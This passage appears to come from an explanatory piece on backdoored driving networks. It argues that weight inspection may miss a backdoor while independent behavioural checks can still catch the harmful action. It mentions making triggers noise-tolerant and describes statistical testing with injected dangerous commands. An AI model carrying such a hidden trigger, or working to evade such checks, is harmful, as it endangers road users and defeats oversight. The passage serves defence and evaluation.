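These results concern whether an inspector can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, or a triggered input from an ordinary one. They don't show that a dangerous action will go unnoticed. A backdoor that causes a crash still has to change what the vehicle does. A distance check with its own reliable sensors could flag the acceleration in the ring-road crash, even if inspecting the weights did not reveal the backdoor.

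Such a check can still react too late, receive corrupted measurements or miss a harmful action that looks normal.

The constructions also have not yet worked on a moving vehicle. Their triggers are precise changes to a digital input, and on the road those changes would have to survive the camera, the lighting and the vehicle's motion. This obstacle may be temporary, since Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make a signature-based trigger tolerate some noise.

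Behavioural checks are also easier to test than methods that search for triggers. Testers can't list every trigger, but they can take a clean policy and replace its commands with dangerous ones, such as full acceleration behind a stopped car. If the vehicle prevents the harm in each of 300 independent runs, the result supports a failure rate below 1% for that mix of manoeuvres and scenes, whatever trigger or hidden weights might have produced the commands. An attacker would pick the worst moment, so the testers should include the shortest gaps, the wettest roads and the slowest computer cycles as well as typical conditions.
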